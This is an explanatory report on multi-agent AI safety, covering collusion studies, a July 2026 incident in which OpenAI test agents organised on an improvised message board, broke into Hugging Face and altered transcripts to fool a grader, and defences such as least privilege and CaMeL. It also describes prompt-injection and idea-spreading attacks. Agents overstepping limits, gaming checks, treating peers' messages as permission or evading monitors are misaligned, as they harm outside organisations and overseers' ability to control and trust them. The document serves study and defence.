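| Result, out of 19 models | Neutral private channel | Told to maximise joint reward |
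|---|---|---|
| Message rating rose by at least one point | 2 | 15 |
| Pair gained any advantage from its actions | 11 | 15 |

The gains that 11 of the 19 models showed in the neutral version are less worrying than they look, because about half of the models would show some gain by chance. Averaged over all 19, the private channel clearly raised the message rating, by 0.51 points, but the increase in coalition advantage was not statistically significant. Nakamura and colleagues call this gap between messages and actions "collusion on paper".

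Some of the talk may also have been harmless. In one message from the neutral version, an agent claims a task that suits its skills, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. That message would have been welcome on the public channel. The rating scale gives two points for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a small rise in the average doesn't show that agents were colluding. The experiment also couldn't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

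Nakamura and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times in each condition and found that pairs of agents gained a statistically significant advantage from the private channel. They had chosen this model because it had already shown a large effect, so the result is suggestive at best.

Reading the private messages worked well against agents instructed to collude. When a monitor reported suspicious messages on the public board, the pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. In an orchestrator-worker system that lets workers message each other directly, the equivalent would be to copy those messages to the orchestrator or an outside monitor.

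### A worker and its reviewer

Reviewers can stop checking work without agreeing to do so. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of Qwen3.6-27B agents that reviewed each other over ten rounds. Each agent was supposed to approve its partner's work only after receiving the complete log. But the agents could exchange only about 1,000 characters per round, and the logs were usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, so the only verdict the rule permitted was to reject.

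After each round, the agents learned whether their verdicts matched the actual quality of the work. The work was correct about 87% of the time, so an agent that followed the rule was usually told it was wrong. A matching verdict earned 10 points, so approving without evidence earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earned 1.3. No agent approved without the log in the first round, but every agent had done so at least once by the sixth. Across all ten rounds, both agents approved without evidence 65% of the time.

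A penalty for approving bad work is an obvious remedy, but it has to grow as workers improve. Suppose a matching verdict earns 1 point, a mismatch costs 1 point, and approving bad work costs a further λ points. If p is the chance that the work is correct, rejecting without evidence pays better only when

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

At 87% correct, the penalty has to exceed about 11 points. At 99%, it has to exceed 196.

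Luo and colleagues instead trained the model to base its verdict on whether the log had arrived. Joint approval without evidence fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks. When the complete log did arrive, the trained agents still approved about as often as before.

Luo and colleagues call the original behaviour collusion, but one of their tests suggests a correlated failure, in which each agent learned the same bad habit from its own feedback. They paired an untrained agent with a trained one that nearly always followed the rule. The untrained agent still approved without evidence in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. If the agents had been trading approvals, the untrained agent should have become much stricter when its partner stopped approving.

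The agents in these pairs were peers, and each was both worker and reviewer. But if the habit comes from feedback, a reviewer under an orchestrator could learn it too, even if no agent reviews its own work. For example, an orchestrator might give negative feedback each time a cautious reviewer delays a good release. Starting a new reviewer for each job would keep that feedback from carrying over. A reviewer also needs a channel large enough for the evidence, which a system of short reports may not provide.

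### Collusion led by the orchestrator

An orchestrator is better placed than any worker to organise collusion. It chooses what information each worker gets, decides which reports to accept and writes the account that the user sees. It can also ask for improper help in the briefs it gives workers, as DeepSeek's orchestrators often did in tests by Ying and colleagues.

Few studies directly test orchestrators that collude with their workers. The nearest evidence comes from a simulated hospital in which Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to pursue a hidden goal. One agent, the provisioner, controlled supplies that all the departments needed. On a scale where 0 is the best result the colluding agents could get, covert groups that included the provisioner scored 0.02 to 0.08, and groups of departments without it scored 0.2 to 0.32. The provisioner did not assign work, but its control over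 shared resources resembles an orchestrator's control over briefs and results. Nakamura and colleagues recommend monitoring such powerful agents more closely.

An orchestrator with a harmful goal may not need other agents to collude with it. It could split the goal into tasks that each look harmless, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. A search for agreements between agents would then find nothing, because only the orchestrator would be coordinating the harm.

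### Hidden messages in ordinary text

Early experiments on steganography tested whether language models could hide messages at all. In 2024 research described by Hammond and colleagues, one model had to pass a secret to another while an equally capable model read their messages. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the older GPT-2 could not do it. Success rates rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current risk, but the effect of shared background may still matter because copies of one model under an orchestrator often have a great deal in common. Other research on how colluding agents might evade monitors gives overseers reason not to depend on text alone.

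Rose and colleagues tried to detect collusion from models' internal activity as well as their text. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity, on committee discussions in which some agents had been told to collude. They then applied the probes to blackjack games in which colluding players passed information about the cards through innocent-looking public signals. Strong Claude models that read the transcripts could not tell these games from honest ones without examples of the signalling. When Claude Sonnet was given examples from the committee discussions, it identified 11 of the 20 colluding games.

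For each of the four models tested, the best method of combining the probes scored a colluding game higher than an honest one at least 99% of the time. But no single method was best across all models and tasks, and an overseer would have to choose one before knowing what kind of collusion to expect.

The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents had begun to collude without being instructed to. In one of those settings, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes. The other 227 may have contained hidden messages, but tacit collusion and correlated failure also leave no agreement in the transcript. Probes also require access to a model's internal activity, which a company using the model through an online service usually lacks, so it would need the developer to run them.

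## How isolated OpenAI agents formed their own hierarchy in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but the agents formed their own hierarchy, posting requests, assignments and results in abbreviated English on a shared message board. They had no need to hide these messages in ordinary text, and OpenAI did not detect the activity until about a week after the break-in.

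While OpenAI was still investigating, Fortune (2026) quoted someone pressing the company for answers, who asked whether "the top-level agent" knew about the hacking or whether its subagents' values had drifted from its own. The question presupposes an ordinary orchestrator, which OpenAI had not set up, although one agent began to act like one less than a day after the board appeared.

Most of what is known comes from two investigations published on August 26. OpenAI released a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the independent investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. For comparison, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate incidents involving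 Claude models.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained the main model, which matters for explaining the agents' behaviour.

### From a request for help to a shared board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

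Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents shared a service for installing software packages. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed signs of other agents there. It found that it could create folders whose names the others could read, and used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

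Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without using the intended flaws. Submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score, but the agents had read the public paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating. They spent the next few days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the grader worked.

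### How one agent became a coordinator

About ten hours after the first request for help, another agent with the same task found the board. This second agent had a much larger budget left, so the first agent sent it notes and handed over the research. The limit on the first agent's run therefore did not end the project that agent had started.

The second agent reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments, most of them about making cheating look legitimate to the imagined grader. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators became more active. These figures are uncertain because METR compared counts from two different ways of identifying assignments.

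Agents that accepted the coordinator's assignments often passed parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. The share also measures only how widely the coordinator's work spread, since an agent counted even if it received only one piece of it.

One project shows how the layers worked. The coordinator wanted to know what happened when the grader ran, but an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer. The coordinator put several agents in charge of the problem, one after another, and told them to recruit agents that had little budget left. Each recruit would risk failing its own task to set up a program that would send information to the board after the recruit had stopped. One recruit, with technical help from several other agents,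 revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader.

Recruiters sometimes pressed reluctant volunteers. One agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its own task, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, saying the result would help hundreds of agents. The volunteer had already reasoned that "We should obey collective", and it appears to have decided to go ahead.

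The result resembled an orchestrator-worker system in some ways but not in others.

| Feature | Designed orchestrator-worker system | OpenAI agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's role | Assigned by the developer | Taken up by an agent that inherited another's notes |
| Workers | Started by the orchestrator for its job | Already running, each with its own task |
| Number of coordinators | Usually one | Several, which changed with the project |
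| Who can read an assignment | The orchestrator and the worker | Any agent that found the board |
| Control over workers | Tools and permissions set in the framework | Persuasion and informal rules |

The informal rules included naming an owner for shared resources, asking others to hold an action, and vetoing a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate announced a countdown, received no veto, and restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when none replied.

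After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. A signature could show that a message came from the agent that had first claimed a name, but not that this agent had any right to give orders. In a designed system, that right would have to come from a person.

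Assignments explain how the agents organised the attack better than why they joined it. METR had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels carefully. The first coordinator was not one of the attack's main leaders, which included the first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

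### When agents treated each other's messages as permission

Some agents knew they had no permission to attack Hugging Face but accepted permission from each other. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised its task did not cover real outside systems and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned that "GO authorization arrived!" and continued.

An agent could treat the lack of an objection as permission. One agent found credentials for a cloud service and noted that nobody on the board had asked the others to hold off using them. It concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to, following the board's rules instead of the limits set by its task.

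The same deference sometimes restrained agents. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first dropped it. The agent that vetoed it appears, from its name, to be the one that had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials. If so, the same agent objected to deceiving a person while helping with the break-in.

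Other agents refused outright to join the attack. One called it "clearly unethical", and OpenAI reports that some took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. An overseer might approve of that aim but would still have to investigate the actions. Refusals seem to have been uncommon. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

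Agents that refused to take part did not alert a person either. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered doing so, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others saw no easy way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the board instead. Some agents found the board, recognised wrongdoing and still told nobody outside, so the Cooperative AI Foundation's suggestion that potential informers never found the board cannot be the whole explanation.

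### Did multi-agent training cause the behaviour?

OpenAI trains its models to delegate and exchange messages through an official collaboration tool. It believes this training generalised, so models that had learned to benefit from collaboration also looked for ways to collaborate when they did not have the tool.

Its evidence comes from reviewing the reasoning that models wrote during training. In rare cases, agents without the tool left notes in shared systems, often to aid their own memory. Other agents found the notes, realised that other agents were there and began leaving messages in the same place. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

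This is good evidence that the behaviour became more serious during training, but weaker evidence about where it began. OpenAI could test its explanation by training two otherwise similar models, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and comparing how often each looked for other agents. The published evidence does not include such a comparison.

A more direct explanation is that the internal model learned to use message boards by using them during training. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in the package service, starting with a request for a missing file. OpenAI says the model behind the July board trained while this earlier board was in use. If messages helped agents complete blocked tasks, training would have rewarded posting them. Both explanations could be true, since team training could have given agents the idea and rewards on other tasks could have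 reinforced the behavior.

Multi-agent training probably helps most to explain why agents accepted assignments, because a subagent has to learn to do that. It is less necessary for explaining why they looked for help, because OpenAI had also trained the internal model to be persistent, and agents became more likely to use the board as they reasoned more about a task.

METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that the behaviour would be less worrying as a side effect of subagent training than as a general strategy that models learn because it earns rewards. A developer could change how it trains subagents, but a general strategy could emerge from many kinds of training.

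### Warnings that did not stop the agents

OpenAI had several opportunities to discover the problem before the attack.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
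| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package service | Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers on July 11, eight days before the last of these alerts. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, not knowing that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

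OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it did not run those monitors on these evaluations. It says the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging because it suggests the reasoning contained clear warnings. However, OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and it did not publish a false-alarm rate with the claim. The June 27 alert also shows that people can receive a warning in time and still let the agents continue.

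### Altered transcripts and the search for causes

Agents altered parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, to make a tool appear to return a result it had not produced. METR's search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher. Every case METR found was a small test. The alterations were aimed at fooling the automated grader, and the investigators found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive people.

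OpenAI's technical report appears to conflict with this finding. It says none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, yet METR found false results in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may mean that agents did not change records after the system had stored them. METR found no successful case of that either, but a false result can mislead a monitor even when it is recorded accurately.

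The chain of thought was more reliable here. Agents often wrote openly about their plans to tamper, and their transcripts showed the steps they took to prepare. A monitor that read the reasoning as well as the results of tool calls would have had a good chance of noticing the deception, but it could have missed it if it read only the results.

Incomplete records caused more trouble at first. OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, many of them chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. In that set, METR could find the author of only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI then searched for any use of the main board and supplied a larger set. With it, METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them and identified the likely agent behind another six. An overseer who collects only the transcripts that look suspicious may therefore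 miss most of the group.

The investigators could tell who sent a message more easily than why the group acted as it did. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used orchestrator-worker systems of GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them, often with several layers of subagents. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. The agents reading the transcripts made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One failed to make clear that a misleadingly labelled change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The investigators checked what they could by hand but could not rule out deliberate deception.

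### What OpenAI changed

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. For the more capable Astra models, the rule also covers all other tool use. The company also tightened the isolation of its test environments.

The new stopping rule reverses the burden of proof. People on call who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, so up to an hour could pass between finding the activity and pausing it. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on the board 26 minutes after the first breach. The rule would have prevented that only if an earlier sign, such as the board itself, had triggered the alert. OpenAI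 plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate, and is working on automatic shutdown for when nobody responds.

In training, OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely or asking for clarification. It is also teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Getting the right level of distrust will be difficult in an orchestrator-worker system, because workers still have to accept legitimate briefs. A worker could learn to trust only the framework's official channel, but that would not help if the orchestrator had already adopted a harmful goal from elsewhere.

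OpenAI stopped all work with the internal model and temporarily paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, so the same model's behaviour can depend heavily on the system around it.

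### A similar incident with less organisation

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a smaller incident in its own cybersecurity testing that summer. It ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

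According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities. Unlike OpenAI, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to avoid using it. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that Mythos 5 agents coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created, but it considers this less serious than the coordination at OpenAI.

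In August, the institute was unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the open-source project. The agent's beliefs matter for the comparison because many of the OpenAI agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

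Even so, the agents in the institute's incident took unsanctioned actions against real targets without hundreds of others encouraging them, which makes it harder to blame everything on OpenAI's message board.

### How much did the group change its members?

The Cooperative AI Foundation sees the OpenAI incident as a warning that many agents can misbehave together. It argues that harmful behaviour can spread from one agent to another, or from a shared environment to many agents at once, even if the model has no lasting hidden goal. Tests that look for such a goal in a single agent would miss this danger. The foundation based its account on OpenAI's August 5 talk and acknowledged not knowing how strongly behaviour had spread.

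METR's findings support part of this argument. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Shared information clearly changed what the agents did, but it may not have changed their goals, because nearly all of those that joined in the busiest hour were already interested in the grader. Copies of one model with similar tasks and the same false belief might have made the same choice once they knew the method. To separate these explanations, a developer could rerun the agents with a board that contained technical findings but no orders or appeals to help the group.

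The foundation also predicts that groups like this will tend towards more ambitious goals, because agents with ambitious goals need more help and so have more reason to recruit others. It expects the groups that survive attempts to remove them to be the most persistent. The foundation admits that this incident is mixed evidence, since the agents remained focused on passing a test. The first coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack when it found no link between Hugging Face's systems and its task, although its run ended shortly afterwards.

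The board more likely returned after OpenAI erased it because the model still tended to form such groups than because the original group survived. The agent that started the new main board came from a new run and did not know that other agents had already set up a smaller one. If the tendency does lie in the model, erasing a board or stopping a coordinator would only delay the next group, unless the developer also changes the model or the conditions that led agents to look for help.

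It is also unclear how much the group helped its members. METR believes the agents reached some technical milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have reached. But they never found a general way to defeat the grader they imagined, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination was a distraction. An agent working alone could have passed the test by submitting the flag it had calculated, but agents on the board warned each other that this would fail.

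## Limiting damage and stopping a multi-agent system

The OpenAI agents could organise because a service meant for installing software also let them leave each other messages. A developer who builds a team on purpose can decide in advance what each agent can reach. Dividing the work should help most here, because a single agent needs every permission that any part of the job requires.

### Giving each worker only what it needs

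Least privilege is the security principle of giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The bug-fix team already keeps the web tool and the publishing service apart. It could also restrict the reader agent to one site, and give the coder only its own copy of the repository and no internet connection. The releaser could get a key that publishes only one product and expires in the morning. The team can also limit each worker's time and tokens, because a misled agent can do less harm in ten minutes than in a night.

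An agent's credential has to carry narrow permissions because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is allowed to do there.

Workers often inherit the orchestrator's tools by default, so developers have to set these limits themselves, and software should enforce them. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery system in which a supervisor delegates to specialised workers. In strict mode, the software removes every tool outside a worker's role, so a literature-search agent cannot start an expensive simulation. A permissive mode for debugging gives every worker all the tools, so an overseer should check that nobody has left it on.

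The orchestrator needs limits too. In GitHub's *OrchestratorOps*, a design for automated work on the code-hosting platform, the developer lists which workers an orchestrator may start and limits how many. The list would stop a misled orchestrator from starting any other worker, but not from giving a listed worker a bad task.

### The bug fix under Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three abilities in one session: to read untrustworthy text, to access private data or sensitive systems, and to change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule assumes that nobody can yet reliably detect prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is meant to apply until somebody can.

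| Agent | Reads untrusted text | Has sensitive access | Can change things or communicate outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Yes | Yes, the release credentials | Yes |
| Reader | Yes | No | Only by requesting web pages |
| Coder | Through its brief | The program's source code | Only in its copy of the repository |
| Releaser | Only if its brief contains some | Yes, the release credentials | Yes |

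The single agent breaks the rule. The releaser never opens the public page, but if the orchestrator copies part of the reader agent's report into the releaser's brief, the releaser still reads untrusted text. It then has all three properties and breaks the rule too.

For coding agents with access to internal systems, Meta suggests a stricter approach of tracking who wrote each piece of data and filtering what enters the agent's context by author. In the bug fix, the system would have to treat a summary of strangers' comments as strangers' text, even after the orchestrator had reworded it.

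Using several agents protects the release by creating a break in context. A single agent could get much of the same protection by working in two sessions, if software cleared its context and changed its credentials between them.

### What should pass from the reader to the releaser

Suppose a planted comment persuades the reader agent to report that the new version must also go to a second download site, which an attacker controls. Whether this affects the release depends on what the releaser can receive.

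| What the releaser receives | What the planted comment can do |
|---|---|
| A free-text brief that draws on the reader agent's report | Add an instruction to publish to the second site |
| Fixed fields, such as the affected version and component | Make the reader agent choose a wrong value |
| One approved action, to publish the tested version in the usual place | Nothing to the releaser's instructions, though the program itself may contain a malicious line |

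If the fields allow 12 versions, 40 components and 5 levels of severity, the reader agent can send 12 × 40 × 5 = 2,400 different reports. An attacker who fully controlled the reader agent could choose the most damaging one, but none of them would mention a second site. This limit holds only if the fields are narrow. GitHub can give each worker typed inputs, but an input that accepts any text would also accept an instruction.

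Ordinary software should check the fields and pass them on, because an orchestrator that reads the reader agent's prose may follow the planted request, and it has the authority to brief the releaser.

The coder is harder to protect because it needs instructions for reproducing the crash. These may take a paragraph, so some text from strangers will probably reach it. The team can limit what the coder can do, but it may still write a line of code that carries out a planted request. Fixed fields stop the comment from redirecting the releaser, but they don't make the published program safe, so somebody still has to test what the new version does.

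### Keeping instructions and data apart

Researchers have developed more general ways to keep untrusted text away from powerful agents. In Willison's Dual LLM pattern, one model plans the work from the user's instructions alone, and a second model with no tools reads the untrusted text. In CaMeL, which builds on this pattern, the planning model writes a short program. Other software runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of data and checks security rules before each tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, and completed about as many tasks as before.

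That result was for single agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the protection survives delegation. They built an orchestrator with two workers, one that read a database and one that sent messages. All three agents used CaMeL and ran GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address.

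The attack worked even though every agent had its protection switched on. The database worker and the orchestrator kept to their plans because both treated the database's contents as data. But the orchestrator put the summary into the messaging worker's brief. That worker treated its whole brief as a trusted instruction, so it sent the applicants' details to the colleague and to the outside address.

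To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model can use in its program but cannot read. They compared this version, multi-CaMeL, with the alternatives on a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

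Most of the measured benefit therefore comes from protecting each agent separately. The last 0.2 points may matter more than they seem, because an attacker who knows about the weakness can target it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, separate protection cannot guarantee the safety of any team with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data.

Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an unprotected team, but the loss is modest for the strongest models and tends to shrink as models improve. Simpler defences can reduce task completion much more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, an injection detector cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 61% to 32%, while repeating the user's request raised it to 70%. GPT-4o is an old model, and such figures are hard to interpret because the planted text in some AgentDojo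 tasks replaced information that the agent needed, so no agent could have completed them.

The multi-CaMeL tests also measured only whether planted text could change the agents' plans, and used no rules about the data itself. In the bug fix, a malicious line could pass through the data channel into the program without changing any agent's plan. To catch it, the team would need a separate rule, such as one that bars a release from contacting any new address without approval.

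### How harmful instructions spread

When all the agents share one machine, an attacker may need to mislead only one of them. With separate permissions that let only the releaser publish, an attacker who reaches the reader agent still has to get the harmful idea to the releaser.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to adopt them and pass them on. The agents were peers with no orchestrator. In one experiment, six agents worked on the same programming job, shared files and could message each other. One began with instructions to spread an ideology. Any other agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly promoted that ideology at the end.

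Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a call for AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, generally spread more easily. Few agents adopted either kind of cause when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to persuade the rest. A misled worker under an orchestrator is in a similar position, so having an orchestrator may slow the spread. However, the researchers had optimised the messages for a team in which the first agent could reach everyone.

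A second experiment tested whether ideas survive when agents lose their context. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then kept only their files. Some messages asked for a specific action, which could be harmful. Agents passed on such a message in 55% of attempts when they had saved it in the file that the framework loads into their instructions. When they had saved it in another file, they passed it on in 17% of attempts, mostly because they never brought it up.

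If an infected agent passes an idea on with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/p others. This threshold is about two agents when p is 55% and about six when p is 17%. Making the instruction file read-only should therefore slow the spread considerably.

More capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about self-spreading ideas worked much better than choosing a stronger model. It made agents almost totally immune, even after the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They consider the current risk real but limited, and the Cooperative AI Foundation describes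 it as easy to mitigate for now.

A warning may not help against subtler influence. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) placed six agents in a line, all running the same small Qwen model. They instructed the first agent to favour a number that the model associates with a particular animal. Agents further along the line then named that animal more often. No message in the conversations mentioned the animal, so a monitor that searches messages for harmful content would find nothing.

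The effect weakened along the line of agents. Talking about any number changed the agents' answers, so the fairest comparison is with random numbers. For lions, the average effect fell from 20 times the random level at the first agent to twice the random level at the sixth. The effect was still significant at the last agent for only three of the ten animals.

The effect on truthfulness was very small. When Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers chosen to make the model more truthful with numbers chosen to make it less so, in a line of three agents, the third agent's accuracy differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points. A related effect, in which a model picks up a bias through training on another model's output, also seems fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found it noisy and heavily dependent on context.

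Weckbecker and colleagues expect hub-and-spoke systems to be particularly vulnerable, because the influence needs only a few steps to get from one agent to another, but they did not test such a system. The associations differ between models, so running the reader and the releaser on different models should weaken the effect. Limiting messages to fixed fields would also leave little room for a hidden cue.

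Ordinary false beliefs can spread between agents too. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), all 13 models tested made significantly more factual errors under social influence.

Once an idea has spread, restarting one agent may not remove it, because the others can pass it back through messages or shared files. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that an overseer may have to reset most of the infected agents at once. In an orchestrator-worker system, that means clearing the shared memory and files as well as starting new workers.

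### Stopping every agent

A single agent is easier to stop because it has one loop and one set of credentials. In a multi-agent system, a rule such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for severe alerts is useful only if the people on call can halt every agent.

Halting the orchestrator prevents it from starting more workers but may leave existing ones running. On GitHub, a worker that the orchestrator calls runs as part of the orchestrator's run and finishes before it does, while a worker that the orchestrator dispatches runs separately and can keep running after it ends. Calling workers is safer for a job that somebody may need to stop quickly. A team that dispatches workers can give them all the same tracking ID and search for it later, but the search would miss any process that a worker had started on another machine without the ID.

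An operator can revoke credentials without finding every worker. Once the publishing service rejects the release key, even a forgotten worker cannot use it to publish. A key that expires after 15 minutes gives some protection when nobody notices a problem. But revoking a key during a release could leave some users with the new version and others with the old one.

For the bug fix, a sensible order would be:

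1. Halt the orchestrator and revoke the release key.
2. Stop every worker, along with any process it has started.
3. Save the transcripts and shared files before rebuilding anything.
4. Withdraw the release and restore the last version of the program from before the job.
5. Restart with new contexts and clean memory files.

The framework should handle stopping the agents, because an agent that can halt the others can misuse that power, as Anthropic's agents did when they disabled each other.

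The team can easily restore the program from version control, but nobody can recall data already sent to an outside address. The team could publish to 1% of users first and wait an hour, so that a leak discovered in that hour would affect few people.

### Why corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group

A stop order is more reliable if the agents do not resist it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives Nate Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition of a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not try to deceive or manipulate its programmers, and tends to repair safety measures that break. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from submissiveness, or following any instruction, including a malicious one. A submissive worker would stop even if the instruction came from a stranger's comment.

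Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that agents which are corrigible on their own can be incorrigible as a group. They started from a simpler game with one agent, which does not know how much its planned action is worth to a person. The agent can act at once, wait for the person's decision or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The person knows the action's true value, u, but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves it with probability

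e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1).

A larger β means the person makes more errors. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as either alternative. If its belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). With σ and β both equal to 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to decide without asking.

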